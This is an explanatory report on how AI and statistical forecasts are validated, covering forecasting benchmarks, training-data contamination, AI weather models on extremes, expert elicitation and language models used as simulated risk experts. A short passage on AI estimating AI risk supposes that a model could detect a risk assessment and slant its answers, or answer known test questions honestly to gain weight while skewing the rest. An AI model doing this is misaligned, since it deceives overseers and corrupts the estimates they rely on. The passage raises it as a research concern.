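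Readers can also miss mistakes in a model they can read. In experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), about 3,800 people in total used models to estimate apartment prices. Those who could see a simple model's formula predicted its output better but were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, perhaps because they had too much detail to take in. Most participants were not experts, and a trained validator might do better, but the reserve formula is also completely readable and still contains a hidden assumption.

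### A language model inside a readable formula

There may be no interpretable substitute for a language model that draws its forecasts from news and documents. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, proposes limiting the language model to one step of a conventional calculation. It reads the evidence and gives probabilities for four states of the market, ranging from favorable conditions to a crisis. A formula then combines these with declared assumptions about how markets move between states:

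combined probability ∝ (language model's probability)ʷ × prior probability

The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the language model's answer counts.

A validator can examine this formula, and it has a weakness. Suppose there are only two states, crisis and no crisis, and the declared assumptions give a 10% chance of a crisis. The language model also answers 10%, partly because crises are rare. With a weight of 1, the combined probability is

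(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

even though both inputs were 10%. The formula treats the language model's answer as new evidence, but the rarity of crises already influenced that answer, so it counts twice. With a weight of 0.5 the result is still only 3.6%. A validator can find and correct this problem because the formula is there to read, but the language model's own 10% is as hard to examine as it was before.

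## What a record of past forecasts can show

If nobody can examine how a language model arrived at a 10% chance of a crisis, its user could ignore the reasons and look at the results. The argument for doing so is that a forecast only needs to be accurate, and anyone can measure accuracy by waiting for the outcome. On this view, a forecaster that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate, so nobody needs to inspect its assumptions.

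The first premise, that only accuracy matters, is more convincing for some users than for others. A family deciding whether to leave before a hurricane needs to know where the storm will go, but not why. A bank may want to reduce a borrower's 12% chance of default, and to do that it has to know whether the risk comes from the borrower's debts or from the state of its industry. Harford adds that forecasts are often valuable because of the process of making them. Scenario planning makes experts and decision makers think through possible futures together, and they miss this if they get a number from a machine instead.

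The other two premises depend on how much a record can prove, which is often less than it seems.

### Testing a loss limit against a year of trading

Back-testing means comparing a model's past estimates with what then happened. The best-known rule is the traffic-light test for value-at-risk models, which the Basel Committee, the international standard-setter for bank regulation, introduced in 1996. Each day the bank states a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Losses should exceed that limit about 2.5 times in 250 trading days, or about a year. Up to four breaches put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The capital requirement rises from zone to zone.

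Suppose the model is correct, so that each day has a 1% chance of a breach, whatever happened on the other days. The chance of exactly k breaches is

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the results for zero to four breaches gives the chance of passing. The same sum with other breach rates shows how often a wrong model passes:

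| True share of days with a breach | Expected breaches | Chance of a green result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the model is correct) | 2.5 | 89% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 13% |

A model whose limit fails twice as often as it should therefore passes almost half the time. Suppose a supervisor thinks at first that a model is equally likely to be correct or to have a 2% breach rate. After a green result, the chance that it is correct is

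0.89 ÷ (0.89 + 0.44) ≈ 67%

so a third of the models that pass would still be wrong.

More data would help. Over 1,000 days, a rule that allowed up to 14 breaches would pass a correct model about 92% of the time and the 2% model only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 days is four years of trading, and by then the bank will probably have changed its portfolio and its model. The test also ignores the size of the breaches. If the limit is $10 million, four losses of $11 million and four losses of $500 million give the same green result.

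### How AI forecasters have scored

AI forecasters now have public records on questions whose answers nobody knew at the time. One comes from FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus, in which developers' bots compete with each other and with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) covers 173 bots and 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score per question of the ten best bots, as a team, against the professionals:

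| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Zero means the two teams did equally well. The scores are based on the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened, multiplied by 100. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a 73% chance and giving it a 60% chance. A gap of 0.26 points is roughly the difference between 60.2% and 60%.

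The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could still be slightly better. The result also applies only to the best bots; a team of all 274 that took part scored −12.08. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular contest for people. AI systems took first and second place in the Cup that ended in September 2026, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, and no AI had won it before. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) counted five AI systems in the top ten a few weeks before the contest ended. He works with one of the companies that enter, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

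Winning a contest is weaker evidence of skill than a good average, because a season of the Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Alexander, and hundreds of people enter. Entrants can also improve their chances of winning by giving more extreme probabilities than the evidence supports. If ten of the fifty questions depend on the same toss-up election, an entrant who gives extreme probabilities on all ten has a worse expected score than one who says 50%, but a better chance of coming first.

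ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, has many more questions. Each round has 500, half of them from prediction markets and forecasting sites and half generated from databases of things like share prices and economic statistics. Its human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Harford gives these figures from fall 2026, on the scale where always answering 50% scores 50:

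| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialized AI system | 68.8 |
| Ordinary members of the public | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | Just over 61 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines several models' forecasts.

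But the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so they and the AI systems have answered different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty and accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison. It also doubts that the market questions are as hard as the institute suggests, since sports databases or climate records can settle some of them.

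A further weakness is that the human record is small. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had an answer by August 2026, compared with up to 3,076 for some AI entries. Those 57 count for half of the superforecasters' overall score.

### Skill that comes from somewhere else

Dominus also examined what the market scores measure. Each market question comes with the price from the prediction market or forecasting site ten days before the forecast is due. A price of 36 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens means that traders put the probability at about 36%. A forecaster who just repeated these prices would score 70.9 on the market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system.

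Of the 527 entries with enough answered questions, 442 scored significantly worse than if they had copied the price they received. With 527 tests, a few entries will look good by luck, and after Dominus corrected for this, none had clearly beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both pass a test that considers them alone.

The benchmark's organizers tested how much the price contributes by running their own models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. The typical score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

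A model's score of 68 on questions with a market price is mainly evidence that it can use a market price. If an insurer uses it to forecast how many policyholders will let their policies lapse next year, which no market trades, the relevant score may be closer to 51.5. These were plain models, and a specialized system that searches for its own evidence would probably do better. A forecast close to the market price could also come from independent work that reached the same answer. The superforecasters saw the prices too.

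Even the score reflects a modeling choice, because its scale depends on the difficulty of all the questions in the pool. The superforecasters' published market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August 2026 because the pool had become harder, although they hadn't changed any forecasts.

A forecasting record can look impressive and still depend on one simple assumption. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) compared Wall Street's estimates of companies' quarterly earnings with forecasts from an AI system made by the start-up Samaya. The AI won 40 of the 50 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin toss, the AI would win 40 or more about once in 84,000 attempts, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

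But large US companies report earnings above analysts' average estimate about three times in four, partly because the companies encourage analysts to set estimates low enough to beat. Someone who knew nothing about the companies and always guessed slightly above the analysts would therefore win about 75% of the time, and would have about a one-in-four chance of winning at least 40 out of 50. Samaya's system may do something much more sophisticated, but the count of wins can't show whether it does. The difference would matter if analysts stopped setting their estimates too low.

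### When the AI has seen the answers

Live contests produce results slowly, so developers often test an AI on past events instead. They give it a question from 2019, tell it to use only what people knew then, and compare its forecast with the outcome. This works for a conventional model if the tester keeps later data out, but a language model may have read about the outcome during training.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked a language model for past values of economic statistics and stock indices. It could often recall the exact figures for dates before its training data ended. They found no such recall for later dates. Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date did not solve the memorization problem. Removing names and dates did not solve it either, because the model could often infer the company or period from the remaining details.

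If a model was exposed to an outcome before forecasting it, a correct forecast is equally consistent with skill and with recall, so no test on that period can show how well the model would have done without that exposure. Failing to detect recall doesn't rule it out, since the model may have memorized more than the tester managed to extract.

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, measured whether such knowledge changes a model's judgment. The test uses US economic statistics for 258 months, from January 2005 to June 2026, exactly as officials had published them at the time. Each of 15 models had to produce eight hypotheses about the market from a month's figures, each with a direction. Jia gave the models four versions of the same task:

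- the statistics with the date and other context
- the statistics with the date but without the other clues to the period
- the statistics with neither
- the statistics with a false date, 66 months away from the real one

Jia then compared the share of pessimistic answers in 11 crisis months, such as September 2008, with the share in 36 calm months. For example, a model that isn't given the date might be pessimistic in 50% of its answers for crisis months and 40% for calm ones, a gap of 10 points. With the date, the figures might be 80% and 40%, a gap of 40 points. The statistics are the same in both versions, so the extra 30 points come from what the model associates with the date.

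All six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025 showed a significant effect of this kind, but none of the three older models that Jia could measure did. The false dates had a similar effect, making models more pessimistic about ordinary figures that carried the date of a crisis. In the most affected models, at least 86% of the answers mentioned the false year. In a smaller test on government bond yields, the date alone changed the gap by as much as 63 points.

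These results show that a model's knowledge of a period affects its answers, but not how much that knowledge would improve its back-test score. Jia cites *Profit Mirage*, a 2025 audit of five AI trading systems. Their returns relative to risk fell by 51% to 62% when they were tested on periods after the models' training data ended. An investor relying on the back-test would have expected at least twice the performance the systems delivered.

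An obvious precaution is to test a model only on events after its training data ended, but the end dates developers state are unreliable. Jia found that some models' knowledge effectively ended up to eight months before the stated date. Kong and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which models know about specific events after that date. A tester can check the date with an audit like Jia's, which cost $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model and needs no access to the model's internal workings, so an insurer could run it on a system it was thinking of buying.

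Search tools can also reveal the outcome a model is supposed to forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) catalogs such problems. In one example, recounted by Kong and colleagues, searches limited to documents from before 2020 still returned results shaped by the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, because the search engine ranked documents by what people had later found important. Web pages can also change while keeping their original publication date.

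Sometimes a model can infer the answer from the question itself. Suppose a tester in December 2026 asks an AI to imagine that it is January 2025 and to say whether a company will go bankrupt before 2030. The tester can only score the forecast if the answer is already known. A company still in business in 2026 could fail before 2030, so the only answer that can already be known is yes. A model that makes this inference can answer correctly without any information about the company.

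Testers who write questions from later news rarely include failed companies, because the news neglects them. The record then contains few of the cases that matter most to a lender. Many researchers ignore these problems. Only 26.8% of the finance papers that Kong and colleagues reviewed acknowledged that the model might have used information from the future.

One early claim that AI had overtaken human forecasters depended on a back-test. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, announced that its system had outperformed the crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that forecasters distrust that kind of result, in this case because there were few questions and the answers had probably leaked.

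### What live tests solve

A live test avoids all this by asking only about events that have not happened yet, so the answer can't be in the training data or a search engine, and the tester doesn't know it either. Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes ForecastBench's results, says this is why the benchmark carries no risk of contamination from training.

A track record takes time to build. A new system joins ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days, when only questions with early answers can be scored. By then the developer may have released a better version. A bank that wants a model with a long record therefore cannot use the latest one.

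It can also be hard to tell which system produced the record. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which did not describe the software around the language model, such as the search tools and the steps it follows. Small technical differences can matter too. When Jia ran one model at two numerical precisions, the estimates of how strongly it reacted to dates fell outside each other's margins of error.

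### Storms missing from the data

The third premise, that past accuracy carries over, fails most clearly when conditions change to something the model has never met. A good average score gives no warning, because unusual cases are too few to affect it. Suppose a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.10 on 990 ordinary questions and a terrible 0.80 on ten questions about crises. Its average is

(990 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.80) ÷ 1,000 = 0.107

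which beats a rival that scores 0.11 on everything, crises included. An insurer that cared mainly about crises would choose the wrong one.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. The researchers trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version learned from all the data. For another, they removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above, on a scale of 1 to 5. For a third, they removed those storms only from the North Atlantic, and for a fourth, only from the western Pacific. They then tested all the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

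All the versions forecast the world's weather about equally well overall. But the one trained on data without strong storms consistently made the Category 5 storms too weak, typically around Category 2, even though it could predict that a storm was coming. In effect, the network had learned that storms don't get stronger than the ones in its data. Nobody had chosen that assumption, and the usual measures of accuracy did not reveal it.

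The versions trained without one region's strong storms did better, with some success on Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned how such storms behave elsewhere. The network could apply a pattern in a new region but could not extend it to storms stronger than any in its training data.

Later work supports this distinction. In April 2024, Dubai had a rainstorm with twice as much rain as any storm from that region in the training data of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model. In a second study, Sun and colleagues found that GraphCast had still forecast the storm accurately eight days ahead. They attributed this to similar or stronger storms from other parts of the world in the training data, and found no evidence that the model had extrapolated from weaker ones.

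In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared how well several AI models and the European weather center's main physics-based model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models do better on many standard tests, but they made larger errors on these events and tended to predict milder extremes than occurred. Their errors grew as events exceeded the old record by more. A physics-based model has an advantage here because its equations still apply when the wind is stronger than ever before.

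Newer models exist than the ones in these studies, and developers can train on simulated extreme storms to fill gaps in the training data. But the FourCastNet experiment's lesson about track records doesn't depend on the model's age. Two versions had nearly the same record, and one of them would have failed when people most needed it. Anyone could have seen the danger by asking which storms were in the training data, without examining the network's internal numbers.

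### Questions of a different kind

A record on one type of question may also fail to carry over to another. Most questions in these contests are about whether something will happen, but a decision maker more often needs to know what will happen if, for example, an insurer raises its premiums by 20%. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions, as if they hadn't fully understood them. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed the best human forecasters.

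Good forecasters seem to get some subjects wrong repeatedly. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the progress of AI every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year, and AI had done so by November. A single miss could be chance, but errors in the same direction year after year are harder to explain that way, and a record that mixes forecasts about AI with those about elections and sports would hide them.

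Human crowds show the same pattern on a larger scale. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts were well calibrated overall but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### The comparison with people

Defenders of AI forecasts can reply that people have the same weakness and usually have no measured record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political and economic experts for years, and his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* found that the predictions were barely better than chance. Harford observes that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, and that only outcomes show which of them have real skill. The long-term care insurers also relied on experience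 from other conditions when they estimated lapse rates.

There is good reason to score human forecasters as well as AI systems. An insurer that demands 300 scored forecasts from an AI system and none from its chief economist is not comparing them fairly. An AI system with a good live record on similar questions is often a better choice than an expert with no record.

A good forecasting record is a weaker reason to leave assumptions unexamined when the forecaster is an AI system than when it is a person. If a hundred insurers ask a hundred economists, some of the errors will cancel out, although a whole industry can make the same mistake, as it did with lapse rates. If the insurers all use the same AI system, they will all share its errors. However, researchers can test an AI system in ways they can't test a person. Sun and colleagues, for example, could remove the strongest storms from a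 network's training data and see what it then got wrong.

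## AI estimates of rare and unprecedented risks

A track record needs outcomes, and the most damaging events provide very few. Take the loss that an insurer expects to exceed only once in 200 years. If that estimate is right, the chance of 20 years without such a loss is

0.995²⁰ ≈ 90%

but if the true risk is 1 in 50 a year, the chance is still

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%.

Someone who initially thought the two risk estimates equally likely to be right should give the lower one only a 58% chance after 20 years without a loss. Reaching 95% would take almost 200 years without a loss.

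Some risks have no precedent. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained certain abilities. Twenty years without such an epidemic would be 94% likely at the lower figure and 74% likely at the higher one, so even a fivefold difference in risk would be hard to detect.

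### Breaking a rare event into steps

Because rare events have few or no past outcomes to learn from, analysts break them into steps that happen more often. An event tree starts from one event, such as a power cut, and traces its possible consequences. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Suppose a company faces 20 serious fraud attempts a year, and a ruinous loss requires three controls to fail during the same attempt. If each control fails 10% of the time, the yearly risk is about

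20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2%

or 1 in 50. If each fails 6.3% of the time, the risk is about 1 in 200. Twenty years without a ruinous loss would hardly tell these apart, but 400 tests of one control would produce about 40 failures at the higher rate and 25 at the lower one, which is usually enough.

The multiplication assumes that the controls fail independently. Suppose that the same manager supervises all three, and that the third fails half the time when the other two have failed. The yearly risk is then about

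20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10%

and testing each control separately would not reveal it.

### Scoring experts on test questions

When a step has no data either, analysts ask experts, usually through the Delphi method. As *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes it, experts give their estimates and reasons independently, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

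Experts can agree after discussion and still be wrong. Roger Cooke's classical model therefore weights them by their answers to test questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers. For each question an expert gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the highest. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. To measure how far an expert departs from this, the analyst calculates

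D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the expected share of true values in each of the four intervals, and sᵢ is the actual share. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. (It comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

If three of the 20 true values are below the expert's ranges, three are above, and the rest are evenly split, D is 6.1 and the score is about 0.10. With six below and six above, D is 30 and the score is about one in a million. The method multiplies this score by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and uses the product as the expert's weight. A badly overconfident expert therefore has almost no influence, however narrow their ranges are.

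Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of combining experts' answers. Combining the experts' full ranges, weighted by each expert's performance, improved predictions by 43% over averaging their middle estimates. Weighting the ranges equally improved predictions by 29%, so about two-thirds of the benefit didn't depend on scoring the experts.

The scores are useful only if skill on the test questions carries over to the question that matters. They also treat the test questions as independent. If ten of the 20 questions are about floods in the same wet year, one misjudgment about that year can make all ten answers wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) tries to correct for this dependence.

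### The Reactor Safety Study

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first probabilistic risk assessment of its kind. It used event and fault trees to estimate the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without one, which could rule out only risks above roughly 1 in 100 per reactor-year.

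Strong criticism of the study led the Commission to appoint a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. The study had stated an uncertainty of a factor of 5, so an estimate of 1 in 20,000 a year had a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that these error bounds were "greatly understated", but could not say how wide they should be or whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low.

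The study's figures could depend heavily on the choice of method, as with its estimate of the probability that three neighboring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If one failure in 100 involves all the rods, it is 10⁻⁶. The study multiplied these two figures and took the square root, which gave 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times as much. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". With so little data, they would have preferred to give only an upper and a lower bound.

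The Commission's staff later found a better way to check the shutdown system. In 659 reactor-years of experience, one such system had turned out not to work, during a test in Germany. With monthly tests, a fault like this goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is out of order when needed is

(1 ÷ 659) × (2 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.00006

which was four to five times the study's estimate.

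The committee accepted the use of expert judgment, noting that racetrack odds, which are only opinions, match race results remarkably well over time. But it complained that the study rarely made clear which numbers were measurements, which were judgments and which came from a model, and that reviewers could hardly follow a calculation from start to finish. One member, Frank von Hippel, also doubted that anyone could use the method to show with confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

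Even people who thought the study too pessimistic agreed that its error bounds were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, but that its error bounds were too small by a factor of 13. In the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the findings might be right even though no one could measure their accuracy.

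In 1979 an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. The study had already identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant causes of a possible meltdown, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history. Months before the accident, Lewis's committee had complained that regulators were not giving these findings enough priority. The study's account of how a reactor could fail was therefore useful even though nobody could confirm its probabilities.

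### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has applied the same approach to cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present nine models of how AI could increase the damage from attacks. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
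2. Divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate each factor without AI, from past incidents and expert advice.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, that could indicate how much AI would help.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.
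6. Draw many random values from the experts' ranges and combine them into a distribution of yearly damage.

Each expert had to give 50 estimates per scenario, with ranges and reasons. Nine human experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

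In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because the factors multiply, such gaps compound. If the simulated experts gave half the human figure for the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage, their total would be

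0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

of the human one. In fact the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large.

The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another than the humans did, and they sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI system, contradicting what the researchers had told them about its abilities. Human experts made mistakes too, including one who estimated that a factor would be only a third as large with AI as without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

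A reader of SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, suspected that experts would give better estimates if asked directly for the total risk. That would avoid the compounding, but two experts who gave very different totals might not know why. Murray and colleagues publish every factor so that experts can find where they disagree.

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware exercise with other models. (Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's report.) GPT-5.1's estimates stayed fairly close to those of the human experts, while Claude Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases than the experts did when the attackers' AI was more capable. Simulated experts' estimates can therefore be well below or above those of human experts in the same scenario, depending on the model and the instructions.

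Asking one model to play different experts adds little variety to its estimates. Experts played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round, and by only 0.5 points after reading a summary of one another's answers. When different models played the same expert, the gap was 4.8 points and hardly shrank. The range of answers from one model's panel is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the estimate is.

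The exercise also uncovered a hidden assumption. Both models' estimates of the damage from a successful attack started too low, even below the figure without AI. The instructions said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The human experts had estimated the amount paid, but most of the simulated ones started from

0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000

which is the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. Lorenz and Fritz found this by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. Asking nine busy experts to start again would have been much harder.

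### When AI estimates the risks of AI

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop of 22 experts, who saw promise in simulated experts but also raised objections. (Some of Jackson's co-authors work at SaferAI.)

The most distinctive concern about using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circularity, because the system making the estimate is built in the same way as the systems it assesses. This could cause errors even if the system has no aims of its own. If the training data contain little about what the newest AI systems can do, a model may underestimate both its own abilities and those of its successors. A more capable system might also detect that it is being used in a risk assessment and slant its answers.

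The results so far don't show a consistent bias in AI's favor. Sonnet 4.5 predicted less risk than the human experts, but Opus 4.1, from the same company, predicted more. These are old models, though, and researchers can't rule out that newer ones are deliberately skewing their estimates just by checking whether those estimates are too high or too low.

Another objection is that the model's estimates can't be checked against anything outside the model. The catastrophes in question haven't happened, records of near misses are poor, and human experts disagree. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels estimated the chance that an AI-assisted attempt to develop malware would succeed, and their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one panel, but that doesn't show which panel was right.

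Legitimacy is a separate problem. Policymakers may distrust an AI's estimate even if it is as accurate as a human one, and this matters if a government wants to use the estimate to block a product. For example, a company could reasonably object if the only evidence against its AI system came from a competitor's AI system.

Researchers can test simulated experts on questions with known answers, as Cooke does with people. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed a simulated panel the other agents' results, and asked it to estimate the missing figure. Across three benchmarks, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, compared with 12 to 20 points for averaging the other agents' rates. But the simulated experts' ranges contained the true figure in only 39% to 80% of cases. The test questions were also easier to ground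 in data than the real ones, because benchmark scores don't measure how many criminals will attack.

Test questions with known answers can also help identify which models to trust. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models and found that the scores could expose unreliable members. The method is much less effective against models that deliberately skew their estimates than against incompetent ones. A model that can recognize the test questions could answer them honestly, earn a high weight and skew its other answers. A human expert with a financial interest could do the same.

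Using models from several developers makes it less likely that one system's bias decides the result. The finding about roles suggests that this also adds more variety than inventing new characters for a model to play. However, models from different companies still share many errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts.

Panels that mix people and language models address legitimacy as well as accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes earlier work by Abels and Lenaerts, who tested groups of 2 to 16 members. Mixed groups did better than all-human or all-model groups. Individual models were more accurate than individual people, but people's answers varied more. For an AI risk model, people could estimate the few factors that matter most and simulated experts the rest, with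 both estimating enough of the same factors to compare their answers.

### Which checks still work without outcomes

Disclosure needs no outcomes, but a list of assumptions soon goes out of date when AI systems change every few months. Participants in Jackson's workshop wanted a system that records the evidence for each assumption and how confident the modelers are in it, so that they know what to reconsider when news arrives. Some entries might look like this (the figures are invented):

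| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Reason to review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group makes four attempts a year | Incident reports | Medium | New reports show a different rate |
| AI raises the success rate from 5% to 8% | Judgment of nine experts | Low | A more capable AI system comes out |
| The controls fail independently | None | Low | Several controls fail in one incident |

The workshop participants generally agreed that updates should follow events like these, not just a fixed calendar. They also supported sharing general findings widely while restricting details that could help attackers. Outsiders may therefore know that a model assumes independence without seeing the figures it multiplies.

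Analysts can also test sensitivity without outcome data, and measures such as Sobol indices can show where better evidence would help most. With simulated experts, an analyst can also remove evidence and check whether the estimates get worse, as they should. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of a benchmark and the AI agents tested on it, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates fell from 0.92 to −0.40. The estimates had depended on the models' knowledge of those agents.

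Peer reviewers can still question the structure, look for missing scenarios and check the calculations if they can follow them, which the reactor study's reviewers often couldn't. Reviewers of an AI risk estimate also need the exact instructions the AI was given, because a fault like the one in the ransom question doesn't show in the final figure. They should report their reasons as well as their verdict, as METR did when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but disagreed about why.

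Validators can't back-test the final estimate, which would be the most direct test, but they can still assess the model's design and compare parts of it with data. For example, researchers can run a trial in which some volunteers attempt a task with an AI system's help and others attempt it without, then compare the difference in results with what the experts predicted. Such a trial can test the assumed rise from 5% to 8%, but it can't show how many people would attempt the task outside the laboratory.

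## Which AI forecasts the rules cover and who answers for them

All of these checks cost money, so an institution may skip them unless a rule requires them or someone will have to answer for a bad estimate. Most of the rules predate AI agents, so whether they cover a particular AI system often depends on how they define a model.

### A gap in the US guidance for banks

The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Its 2026 guidance applies to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, which includes most machine-learning predictors. The Fed excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", and expects each bank to choose suitable controls for them through its own risk management.

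Suppose a bank estimates borrowers' chances of default with a neural network, then replaces it with a language model that reads each borrower's accounts and gives a probability. The new system serves the same purpose and is harder to examine, but the guidance covers only the old one. If the bank instead asks an AI agent to write a conventional default model, that model still seems to be covered, because the definition doesn't depend on who wrote it, but the agent that chose the model's structure and data is not covered.

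Leaving generative AI out of the guidance matters less than it sounds, because the guidance isn't enforceable for any kind of model. One opinion piece in American Banker argues that the agencies left it out because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks' other duties still apply. Another objects that American Banker readers must now sort out many concerns about AI agents for themselves. Both have a point, but those other duties do little to help a bank decide how to validate a language model's forecast.

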